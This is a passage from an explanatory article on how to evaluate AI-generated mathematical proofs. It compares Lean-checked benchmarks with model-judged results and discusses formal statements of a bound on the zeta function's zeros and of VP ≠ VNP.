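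The Lean tests support much stronger claims about correctness than the work of Jenne and colleagues, which shows only that models produced arguments that another copy of the model accepted. The main remaining risk in the Lean tests is that a formal statement doesn't match the intended problem. This is less likely for Bloom's 68 statements than for the OEIS conjectures because he selected or reviewed them himself.

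A random sample from recent papers, however, has better coverage than FrontierMath Erdős. It can include any field, and a model can cite a known theorem instead of rebuilding it in Lean. FrontierMath Erdős contains problems that interested one mathematician and were selected by another, and seven of them are about a single kind of number set. Its results are little evidence of a model's ability in geometry or differential equations.

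Importance is the hardest to compare. Bloom's choice is subjective, but it at least gives a reason to care about each success. The authors who state a conjecture in a new paper may never have seriously tried to prove it, so the high success rate of Jenne and colleagues does not contradict the 3 percent. It would be useful for experts to check a random sample of their 125 results and rate the importance of each.

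### An English argument with a Lean proof

An evaluator can use both prose and Lean. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. (The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November went further.) According to Leech and colleagues, the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A specialist can read those nine lines, let Lean's kernel check the proof, and read the paper for its ideas instead of searching it for a gap.

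The proofs of VP ≠ VNP work the same way, but the statement takes more work to read. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November 2026, both with Lean versions. The theorem is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of larger tables, but the theorem rules out fast ways to calculate the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

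A Lean statement of this theorem has to define what counts as a calculation. If the definition didn't let a calculation reuse earlier results, the theorem would rule out fewer methods, but Lean's kernel would still accept a proof of the weaker version. An expert who knows the English argument can check whether the definition allows everything it should. Lean ensures that the formal proof has no gaps, though the English proof could still have one.

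Mathematicians can also explain a proof after it has been checked. Astra's disproof of Erdős's problem 1 was a Lean proof built on a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom found he could restate the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and published a sketch of that version. He and Adamczewski are confident that all five of Astra's proofs are correct, but they describe the summaries as placeholders until mathematicians have written proper papers.
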